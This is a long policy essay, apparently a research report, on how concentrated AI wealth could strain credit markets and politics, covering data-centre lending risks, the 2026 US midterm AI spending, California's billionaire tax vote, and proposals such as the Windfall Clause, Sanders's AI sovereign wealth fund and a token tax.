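This protection disappears if AI is very capable but too cheap to be profitable. Open-weight models could then replace office workers while preventing the leading developers from charging enough to pay for their data centres. Both kinds of borrower would struggle to repay their debts at the same time. Investors saw a limited example of this competition in January 2025, when Nvidia's shares lost almost $600 billion of value in a day after DeepSeek's cheap model raised doubts about how many chips AI would need. However, if lower prices led people to use far more AI, data centres might still fill up, although their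 owners would earn less for each task.

### What the central banks and the IMF fear

Official concern grew quickly during 2026. In April, the IMF listed AI investment among the vulnerabilities that "may be less urgent". By October, it considered a fall in AI-related shares and debt one of the three main risks to financial markets, along with higher government bond yields and cyberattacks.

The IMF also tested how banks would cope with a severe global downturn. Banks holding 22 per cent of the world's banking assets would have less capital than regulators require, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Vamvakidis and Wu still describe banks as resilient overall. The test covers a general downturn rather than an AI crash, so it shows how much of the banking system is weak but not how likely AI is to cause these capital shortfalls.

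A fall in AI shares might affect banks indirectly. The ECB judges that euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to a correction in AI assets, but they have strong links with investment funds and other non-bank lenders that might be materially exposed. Vamvakidis and Wu also worry about pension funds and insurers, which have bought more assets that are hard to sell and increasingly rely on the same asset managers. If many of them needed cash at once, they might all have to sell the same assets.

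Hedge funds can spread losses faster because they invest borrowed money. A fund with $25 of its own money and $75 of debt can hold $100 of shares. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, it has $90 of shares and $15 of its own money. It must then sell $30 of shares to return to its original ratio of debt to its own money. Those sales push prices down further, and the fund may sell government bonds too. According to Stan, hedge funds' gross share positions and the loans other investors have taken out to buy shares together equal about 15 per cent of advanced economies' GDP.

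The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one market is now more likely to spread to others. Hedge funds that were reducing their debts amplified the market falls of that autumn, but the effects on other markets were limited and the British financial system held up well. The $4 trillion fall in November is some evidence that the financial system can absorb a large and sudden loss. A loss that lasted for years would be a harder test, because data-centre companies would have to refinance their debts while investors were still pessimistic.

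The Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector in October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). A test that covered only a crash in AI shares would miss the mortgages and software loans that might default if AI succeeded. Regulators would need to run both scenarios, and ideally a third in which AI is capable but unprofitable.

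Governments and central banks may also be less able to respond than in earlier crises. Many governments already have large debts, and inflation makes central banks more reluctant to cut interest rates. The IMF recommends limiting in advance how much banks can lend to AI companies and private credit funds, or making banks hold more capital against such loans. This would make some data centres more expensive to finance, which would be a drawback if AI turns out to be as useful as its supporters expect.

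### The case that the boom is sound

People who think the boom is sound can point to real customers and profits, and to revenue such as Anthropic's. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies that make AI models already account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output.

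Nvidia's revenue is weaker evidence of demand for AI than Anthropic's, because about 93 per cent of it comes from data centres, whose builders order chips based on what they expect to earn later. A chip maker's sales can collapse if demand for AI stops growing, even if it doesn't fall. Suppose cloud companies own 100,000 chips, replace 20,000 a year and add another 60,000. If they stop expanding, their orders fall from 80,000 a year to 20,000, although people use as much AI as before.

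A better test is whether users will eventually pay enough to cover the investment. If $800 billion of equipment and buildings lasts six years on average and investors want an 8 per cent return, it has to earn about $173 billion a year after running costs. If companies spent $800 billion a year for six years, those investments would together have to earn over $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year before costs. Other AI companies have revenue too, some of the investment is not for AI, and Meta and Google can earn part of the return through better advertising. Even so, investors are counting on a very large increase in what people pay for AI.

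That increase is possible. In an analysis they mostly completed in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms were still using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity seemed small. This could mean that AI use has room to grow, or that many firms have not yet found much use for it. AI agents have improved rapidly since then, which supports the more optimistic view of what AI can do but does not show who will profit from it.

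The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is a warning that investors can be right about a technology's growth and still lose their money. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites figures showing that capital spending by listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, even though demand for digital communication kept growing and people later used much of the fibre that the failed companies had laid.

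Overinvestment in AI could be less damaging than the telecoms bust in some ways and more damaging in others. Marciniak notes that highly indebted newcomers built many of the telecoms networks, whereas profitable technology companies are doing much of the AI investment. Microsoft could write off a disappointing data centre and carry on. But chips lose much of their value within a few years, while fibre stays useful for decades, so a company that builds too much AI capacity cannot wait ten years for customers to arrive.

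### What concentration adds

In any investment boom, companies can build too much, push up interest rates and leave lenders with losses. The telecoms bust did its damage even though the industry had many competing companies. Defaults by displaced workers do not depend on concentration either, because they result from automation.

Concentration mainly makes the worst outcome more likely. A lender might make ten equal loans to data centres, each with a different tenant that has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least half the data centres lose their tenants is about one in 16,000. If all ten have the same tenant, there is a one in 20 chance that they all lose it at once, and the lender could lose everything. The average loss is the same in both cases.

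In reality, a fall in demand for AI would hurt all the tenants, so they would not fail independently. Spreading the loans would help less than in this example, although it would still protect the lender from mistakes or lawsuits that affect only one company. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that the danger is also harder to see when separate companies own the data centres. A pension fund's managers may think they have diversified because the fund holds shares in an index, bonds from a property company and a stake in a private credit fund, when all three depend on rent from the same hyperscaler.

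The circular deals worsen this problem, because one developer's failure could hurt its investor, its chip supplier and its data-centre provider, and a single company might be all three. However, the hyperscalers are large and profitable enough to absorb losses that would have bankrupted a telecoms start-up. Concentration in a few rich companies probably makes small failures less harmful and a very large one more harmful.

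## How concentrated wealth can block its own correction

Governments could address most of the harms described so far by taxing AI profits to make up for lost wages, stopping large AI companies from buying their rivals, and limiting how much banks lend to data centres. But each measure would cost somebody a lot of money, and if AI makes those people rich enough, they may be able to block the measure. A disruption that policy could have corrected might then last for decades.

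### How AI profits could become political power

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how this might happen in the worst case. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, calls the scenario a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely outcome bad enough to plan for, and accepts that AI could instead bring abundance and freedom.

The scenario starts when governments, wanting economic growth and afraid of falling behind China, exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy and data protection. They also provide money and security, and they may restrict competition to concentrate resources on the developers closest to AGI. This backing lets the companies borrow cheaply and buy chip makers, power suppliers and software firms. They can also take much of their customers' profit, because a firm that has dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI cannot easily refuse a price rise unless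 a rival offers an equally good model.

AI companies can spend their new wealth on lobbying and campaign donations, but Carvalho also describes less familiar kinds of power. Governments that lose income tax as wages fall have to turn to AI companies for money, and the companies can demand a say in public spending. A supplier could also punish a hostile newspaper by refusing to serve it, or by quietly giving it worse AI agents, which would be hard to prove.

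Workers would meanwhile lose their bargaining power. Carvalho draws on research by Acemoglu and Robinson, who argue that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared unrest. Elites also needed people to run their factories. A strike costs a factory owner money, but a protest by people the factory no longer employs may cost the owner nothing. AI can also make protest harder. Carvalho cites Beraja and colleagues' finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress unrest.

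In the most extreme version, rich families stop needing the market. A family that owns a car factory could make robots there instead, and use them to grow its food and clean its houses. It would then pay no wages and sell nothing, so income, payroll and sales taxes would raise nothing from it.

Finally, people might become less skilled. If AI outperforms 85 per cent of programmers instead of 50 per cent, fewer students will bother to learn programming. The next group of programmers is then weaker, and the same AI outperforms even more of them. Carvalho accepts that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, medical diagnosis and software. The loss of skill is the most speculative part of the scenario, because a student who gives up programming may become a good nurse instead.

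Only the first part, in which companies turn market power into political power, requires the leading developers to keep rivals out. Open-weight models make that part less likely, but the concentration of chips makes it more likely. Even if everyone could run AGI cheaply, employers would have little need for workers. Carvalho expects the winners would then be people who already had capital and connections.

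Carvalho's main proposal is to base competition policy on control as well as market share. Someone who buys 51 per cent of a $100 billion company can have it buy 51 per cent of ten $10 billion companies, and have each of those buy 51 per cent of ten $1 billion companies. That person then controls $300 billion of companies but is entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits. Limiting such pyramids would help against powerful companies, but it would not make employers need workers again. Carvalho also suggests choosing some legislators by lot, like jurors. They would not need campaign money, but they would have less expertise and would not be accountable to voters.

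### Income from AI and income from oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to build schools and run honest courts, because productive citizens pay more tax, while a government funded by oil mainly has to keep the oil flowing. Drago and Laine argue that income from AI would similarly weaken the reasons governments and companies have to invest in people. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because AI keeps improving and never runs out, so rulers would have little reason to develop other sources of income.

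Drago and Laine also suggest treating it as a warning sign if rich countries come to rely on AI companies for revenue as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on all companies provided 11.5 per cent in the average OECD country, and most OECD countries are rich. A government that taxed AI heavily and gave the money to its citizens would also get a large share of its revenue from AI companies, so this share is useful as a warning only alongside evidence of how the government spends the money.

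*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even elites could lose control. Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that wait for human managers, and governments would come under similar pressure. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. Without that need, they could gradually stop serving people, even if nobody planned it. A generous basic income is therefore only as secure as citizens' influence over the government that pays it. Spreading ownership of AI companies might not be enough either, if shareholders no longer understood or controlled what their companies did.

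### Why oil did less damage in Norway

Oil made the Norwegian state rich, but the state remained accountable to its voters. When Norway found oil in 1969, it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service, working courts and a critical press. It taxes oil profits heavily and saves much of the money in a public fund, which was worth more than $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine wrote.

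Venezuela was also a democracy from 1958, but by then it had exported oil for decades under dictators. After a strike at the state oil company in 2002 and 2003, President Hugo Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees. He then had the company pay for social programmes directly, outside the budget that the legislature approved. Many poor people benefited at first, but the legislature lost much of its control over public money.

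The biggest difference seems to be that Norway had strong institutions before the oil money arrived. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Most rich countries would enter an AI boom with Norway's advantage. However, Norway's government owned its offshore oil from the start, whereas AI profits go first to private companies, and a government has to win a political fight to get them.

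Autocracies differ too in how much their people benefit from resource wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine discuss, argue that oil-rich rulers pay for welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. Drago and Laine doubt that this incentive would protect people for long if AI surveillance and armed drones made revolts hopeless.

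The oil curse is disputed. Using data going back as far as 1800, the political scientists Haber and Menaldo found in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make countries more autocratic. Oil states also show how governments behave when they have another source of income, but they can't show how governments would behave if they hardly needed anyone's work. Every oil state has still needed soldiers, police and officials, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

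### What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first big test of AI money in politics. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Anthropic alone earned that much revenue about every ten hours in the third quarter, so the industry could afford to spend far more. The total excludes state politics, where Meta has been funding super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

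The industry is divided. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic had announced a $20 million donation to a nonprofit linked to Public First. Carvalho thought that citizens might have to rely on this kind of "rivalry between elite factions" to protect competition and freedom. But the two networks disagree mainly about safety rules and the powers of the states, so their rivalry may not help anyone who wants to tax AI profits.

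The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher told the AI companies in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of them.

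Leading the Future's largest general-election expense was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". By then the industry was avoiding close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

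The spending seemed more effective in the primaries, where CNBC counted 25 winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed, but a group can get a high success rate by backing favourites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that candidates backed by the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 close races.

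Counting election wins can also understate donors' influence. A donation to a candidate who is sure to win may buy a friendly hearing later, and a politician may drop a bill to avoid becoming a target of campaign spending. White thinks much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress comes from this fear. The industry took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. In 2026 it spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, but he won, so other politicians now have less reason to be afraid.

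The industry has not stopped states from regulating AI either. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California already has a similar law, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, August 2026) reported that President Trump has continued to push for a national law that would override such rules. The state laws are fairly cheap for the companies to obey. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, and the act covers only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These laws are therefore weak evidence that a legislature could pass a measure that would cost AI's owners billions.

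### California's vote on taxing billionaires

California voted on such a measure in the same election. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion. Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*, reports that supporters raised $33.5 million and that wealthy opponents contributed $378.4 million, nearly five times what AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave about $102 million. Voters rejected the tax by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent.

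Such a large contribution can make financial sense. Someone with $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, so spending $100 million is worthwhile if it cuts the tax's chance of passing by more than two percentage points. If 50,000 people each owed $100,000 instead, the total would be the same, but none of them would gain enough to pay for a campaign alone. The people who would benefit from the tax have the same problem, since $5 billion comes to about $128 for each of California's 39 million residents. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups for this reason. Concentrated ownership makes the problem worse, because a single owner may have enough at stake to act alone.

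The incentive also grows with the fortune. If $100 billion earns 20 per cent a year, it becomes about $620 billion in ten years, and the same two-point change is then worth $620 million. But political spending has diminishing returns, because voters who have already seen an advertisement many times are unlikely to change their minds when they see it again.

Proposition 40 failed partly for reasons other than money. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, notes that it divided Democrats. Governor Gavin Newsom said it would drive rich people and their businesses out of California, and he and allies such as the state's largest teachers' union argued that a one-time tax would not solve the state's budget problems. Still, the campaign against it decided the result if it changed the minds of about 3 per cent of voters, which is plausible with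 $378 million spent.

Hong reports that voters also passed Proposition 42, a countermeasure that Hwang says prohibits future wealth taxes. This fits the fear about concentrated wealth better than the defeat of the tax does, because the ban could hinder the union behind Proposition 40, which plans to try again in 2028. A national tax, which Newsom says he supports, would not be subject to the ban.

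### The power that governments and voters still have

Governments can overrule AI companies, as the American government did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. They also control export licences, building permits and electricity connections. This is strong evidence that AI companies are not yet more powerful than governments. It is less reassuring about whether governments will redistribute wealth, because Carvalho expects the companies and the security services to become partners. A powerful state would then protect the public only if voters still controlled it.

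Voters have shown that they can resist. According to Stan, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the day of the midterms. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Data centres need land and power, so local people can obstruct them in ways they cannot obstruct software. But people can oppose a data centre without supporting redistribution, and a developer can often build elsewhere. The 47.2 per cent vote for Proposition 40, whose opponents outspent its supporters by more than ten to one, is better evidence of demand for redistribution.

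### What the argument assumes

For concentrated wealth to block correction permanently, AI would have to replace most workers, including many of the soldiers and officials governments rely on. Nobody has tested this assumption, and the job losses of 2026 are far smaller than it requires. The profits would also have to stay with a small group that agrees on what to prevent. The leading AI companies currently disagree about regulation, but their owners might well unite against a tax on their wealth.

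Political spending would also have to keep working when the public is angry. It mostly failed in the close congressional races of 2026, though it may have worked in California. A handful of elections is too few to show whether it would, especially as far richer owners might spend much more in future. The decline in human skills that Carvalho describes is untested on any large scale.

The argument also assumes that governments will not act while workers still have bargaining power. Norway's experience suggests that strong rules help most if they are in place before the money arrives. A tax on AI profits would probably be easier to pass while employers still need most voters' work, but voters would also have the least reason to demand it then.

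## Taxes, public wealth funds and profit pledges

A country that wants to share AI's profits has to decide what to take from the companies and when. If it waits until they are very profitable, people who have lost their jobs may go years without help, but if it acts sooner, there may be little profit to tax. Sharing the money widely could support demand, since most people spend more of each extra dollar than rich shareholders do.

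The main proposals take different things at different times:

| Proposal | What it takes | When it pays | Who gets the money | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Part of a company's profits | When profits pass 0.1% of world output | Potentially anyone in the world | Don't sign |
| Public wealth fund | Shares in AI companies | When the fund collects dividends or sells shares | Citizens of one country | Move abroad, or stay below the size threshold |
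| Token tax | A percentage of the bill for using AI | When customers pay, once the supplier's revenue passes a threshold | The government of the customer's country | Run a downloaded model |
| Higher taxes on profits and capital gains | Part of profits, and of gains on shares | When a company has taxable profits or an owner sells | The government where the company or owner pays tax | Report profits elsewhere, or don't sell |

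### A pledge to share enormous profits

The Windfall Clause is a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set it out in *The Windfall Clause*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They measured a company's yearly profits before tax against the output of the whole world, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion:

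| Profits as a share of world output | Profits in dollars | Share of profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

The brackets work like income tax brackets. A company with profits of $2.4 trillion, or 2 per cent of world output, would give nothing from the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion from the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion from the last $1.2 trillion. The total would be about $251 billion, a little over 10 per cent of its profits. That is about $30 for each person in the world, or more than $300 for each of the poorest 800 million.

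No company is close to that level. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one company above the lowest threshold, the oil producer Saudi Aramco. Nvidia is now above that threshold too, with a latest quarterly profit of $65.3 billion, or about $260 billion a year. If Nvidia had signed, it would owe about $1.4 billion a year, roughly 0.5 per cent of its profits. Anthropic would owe nothing, because it made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue of about $68 billion a year would be below the threshold even if all of it were profit.

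The amount also depends on how concentrated the profits are. One company earning 9 per cent of world output would give away 1.6 per cent of world output. Ten companies earning 0.9 per cent each would have the same total profits but would together give away only 0.08 per cent. The Clause therefore addresses extreme concentration in one company, but would do little about an industry of several very rich ones.

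O'Keefe and colleagues argue that company directors could legally promise away so much money despite their duty to act in the company's interest, because American courts would judge the promise by its expected cost at the time of signing. That cost is low if enormous profits are very unlikely. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*. Those options eventually made Zuckerberg over $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay from a company valued at about $100 million earlier that year.

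This argument gets weaker as AI companies succeed. In June 2026, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to The Financial Express, so its investors already think very large profits are plausible. They would have more reason to object to the Clause now than in 2020.

The report includes safeguards against a company that signs and then tries to avoid paying. For example, the Clause would count its subsidiaries' profits, so the company could not reduce what it owes by moving profits to them. But a company that never signs owes nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. They defend the Clause mainly because it needs only one company's consent, whereas a tax needs a political majority, and because it could send money abroad.

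Three years after the report, *Democratising AI* (2023) still described the Clause as a commitment companies might make voluntarily, and no leading developer seems to have signed it since. OpenAI, which helped fund the report, had a related arrangement that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It dropped such caps when it restructured in October 2025, and its nonprofit parent received about 26 per cent of the company's shares. If those shares keep their value, they could fund a lot of charitable work even if no company's profits reach 1 per cent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested shares as an alternative to cash, and by 2026 most of the debate was about shares.

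### OpenAI's fund and Sanders's fund

A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or the public budget. OpenAI proposed one on 6 April 2026, in a document that Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) describes as a set of policies for an era of upheaval. The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. The Decoder reports that it would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, and quotes OpenAI's warning that the gains from AI might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

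OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out where the fund's money would come from. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June, the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund, so the proposal was still a long way from becoming law.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont published a much more specific plan on 18 June. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each large AI company to make a one-time transfer of 50 per cent of its shares to the public. It would cover companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Smaller companies would have to transfer their shares when they reached that size. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to split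 off its AI business, and the public would own half of only that part.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The President would nominate them from a list that Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would include specialists in labour, privacy, AI safety and managing large funds. The commissioners would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that they thought would hurt the public.

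The bill would keep taxing a company that moved its headquarters abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. Anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI services would have to report the purchase to the tax authorities, which would make it harder for a supplier to hide its sales. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the penalty for refusing to pay would be only $1 million on top of the shares owed.

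The $200 million threshold would also give companies a reason to avoid crossing it. Suppose a start-up worth $4 billion has $199 million in sales. Another $2 million in sales would cost its owners $2 billion in shares, so they would do better to turn customers away or sell the company's technology to a foreign buyer. The Windfall Clause avoids this problem because a company always keeps at least half of any extra profit. Sanders could avoid it too by taking a small percentage of shares at first and more as a company grew.

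### What half the shares would pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the fund could start by paying every American more than $1,000 a year. That estimate is consistent with the fund paying out 5 per cent of its value each year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million Americans. But the bill also allows the government to spend money from the fund on health care, education and housing, which would reduce the payments.

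Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent of each company after ten years. The payments could still grow if share prices rose faster than the fund sold shares. If share prices fell by 10 per cent, the fund would lose $700 billion and each person's yearly payment would fall by about $100.

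A payment of $1,000 would help a poor family of four substantially, but it would replace only 2% of a lost $50,000 salary. The fund could replace wages on a large scale only if AI companies became many times more valuable. That is quite likely if AI does most of the work, so the fund is more useful as protection against that future than as income today.

The shares would come from existing owners, including ordinary savers. Someone with $100,000 in a retirement fund might have $20,000 of it in AI businesses, and would lose $10,000. Annual payments of $1,000 would take about ten years to make up for that. People with no shares, whom rising profits would otherwise leave out, would gain from the start.

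A tax paid in shares can be collected without first valuing the company, because it takes half of whatever the company turns out to be worth. A tax paid in cash would need a price, and Fortune (2026) points out that nobody knows what a donated stake in OpenAI is worth until the company sells shares to the public. The fund would still need to value private companies to calculate its 5 per cent payout, although it could wait until they were listed.

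Investors might also put less money into new AI companies if the government could later take half of their shares. A one-time tax on existing companies would have a much smaller effect if investors believed it would never be repeated. Sanders's bill would apply to future companies too, so investors would expect to pay the tax.

### A government that profits from the companies it regulates

A government that owned half of the AI industry would lose money whenever its actions lowered AI share prices. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it did not have to consider the effect on a public fund. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in Leddy's article that the government cannot be neutral towards companies it owns, because it also taxes, investigates and buys from them.

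The conflict could also affect competition policy. Cheap open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge, but they also reduce the value of those companies' shares. A government that held $7 trillion of AI shares, and whose voters expected a yearly payment from them, would be tempted to restrict the cheap models. Zuckerman suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that companies like the idea of a fund partly because a public stake could protect them from regulation and Chinese competition.

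Governments already face a milder version of this conflict. The 21 per cent US federal tax on corporate profits gives the government a financial interest in companies' success, much as a 21 per cent non-voting stake would. Public ownership makes that interest larger and more visible, because share prices react at once to a new rule, while tax revenue changes slowly.

Norway reduces the problem by investing its oil fund only in other countries. An American fund could similarly exchange its AI shares over time for a broad mix of investments, which is closer to OpenAI's proposal. It would then have less reason to protect AI companies, but its payments would grow more slowly if AI profits soared. It would also give up its shareholder votes, and Sanders wants those votes so that the public can control the technology.

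Some opponents worry more about government control than about the money. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that government ownership could lead to mass surveillance and a Chinese-style system that rewards approved behaviour, as Fortune (2026) reported. A fund without voting rights would remove one route to such control, but the government would still have power over export licences and contracts, which it has already used against AI companies.

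### Trump's interest in a smaller stake

President Trump liked the idea of public ownership but on a much smaller scale. "It almost becomes a partnership with the American public," he told reporters on 5 June, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). The article says people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 per cent. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payouts, Tom's Hardware reported. The administration had already turned government grants to the chip maker Intel into a 9.9 per cent stake in August 2025. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, though other chip makers' shares had risen too.

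OpenAI was the company most interested in giving the government a stake. On 2 July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI might give the government 5 per cent of its shares and wanted other AI companies to do the same. At a valuation of $1 trillion, this stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $146 per American. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give each person about $7. Even if every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5 per cent of its shares, the yearly payment would be only about $100 per person.

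The timing made some investors suspicious. The government was still deciding when OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 widely, and one OpenAI investor told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move". However, Semafor reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had first offered shares to the administration in 2025, so the wish to win favour may explain the offer's timing better than it explains the idea.

Other companies were less interested. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the government. *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* reports that executives at Microsoft and Meta responded coldly. Altman told Sanders that OpenAI could not support a 50 per cent transfer, according to Fortune (2026).

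The government would probably need a new law to accept the shares. Intel's deal relied on an existing law about chip subsidies, and no such law covers AI developers. PYMNTS adds that Congress might have to approve each payment if the earnings went into the general budget, and that Republicans might prefer to spend the money on tax cuts. Patrick Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, says in Fortune that laws normally set out where such funds get their money and when the government may withdraw it. The administration's existing stakes have no comparable rules.

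The talks had produced no announced deal by late August, and none seems to have followed by December. Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress (Roll Call, 2026). It will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' victory in the midterms improves its chances of a hearing, but Trump could veto it, and the party has not agreed on taking half of any company's shares.

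### What 69 per cent of Americans supported

In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether the government should force AI companies to transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund, and 69 per cent were in favour (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). A poll of that size has a sampling error of about two or three percentage points, so a clear majority of American adults probably supported the idea as Verasight described it.

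The result might have been different if the question had mentioned retirement savings or the risk of lower investment, which voters would hear a lot about in a real campaign. California's tax on billionaires lost in November after its opponents far outspent its supporters. The poll is therefore good evidence that public ownership has broad appeal, but weak evidence that it could win a vote.

### Taxing AI where people use it

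A fund for American citizens would not help a call-centre worker in Manila who has lost a job to American AI. Other governments can buy AI shares, as Norway's $2 trillion fund does. Fortune reports that Canada, Britain and South Korea have begun to set up AI-focused funds, but poorer countries have little money to invest. Sanders's bill would also take half of any AI shares that foreign savers and governments already owned.

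A token tax could raise money for countries with neither AI companies nor savings. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage charge on what customers pay to use AI models. At a rate of 10 per cent, a supplier would owe Argentina's government 10 cents for every $1 a customer there spends on tokens. Suppliers with revenue below a set threshold would be exempt, but larger ones would owe the tax even if they were making a loss. They could not avoid the tax by moving their headquarters or data centres, because it depends on where the customer is.

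Irwin and colleagues want the cloud company that runs the model to keep its own record of the tokens and report the tax due. If tax officials could not verify a developer's token count from outside, they would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors could inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the outside checks and standard rates are not ready, so for now the tax would need these inspections, which developers would resist to protect their secrets.

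Taxing simple sales of AI may not require counting tokens. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, officials can start with the invoice, much as the European Union does when it collects value-added tax from foreign sellers of digital services. Token counts become important when a company sells AI as part of another product, such as office software, and can claim that the AI was worth very little.

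The biggest weakness of the proposed token tax is that it exempts AI that businesses buy as an input. Economists often prefer to tax only final consumers, because a tax on each business in a supply chain builds up in the final price. But under this exemption, a company that replaces its accountants with AI would pay no token tax on work that used to generate income tax. The government would collect the tax mainly from people who use chatbots at home, rather than from companies that replace workers.

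Taxing business use would fix this, but it would not raise much today. The Philippines spends at most about $583 million a year on OpenAI's services, so a 10 per cent tax on that spending would raise at most about $58 million, or 50 cents per person. Spending on AI would have to grow enormously before a tax at this rate could replace lost taxes on wages.

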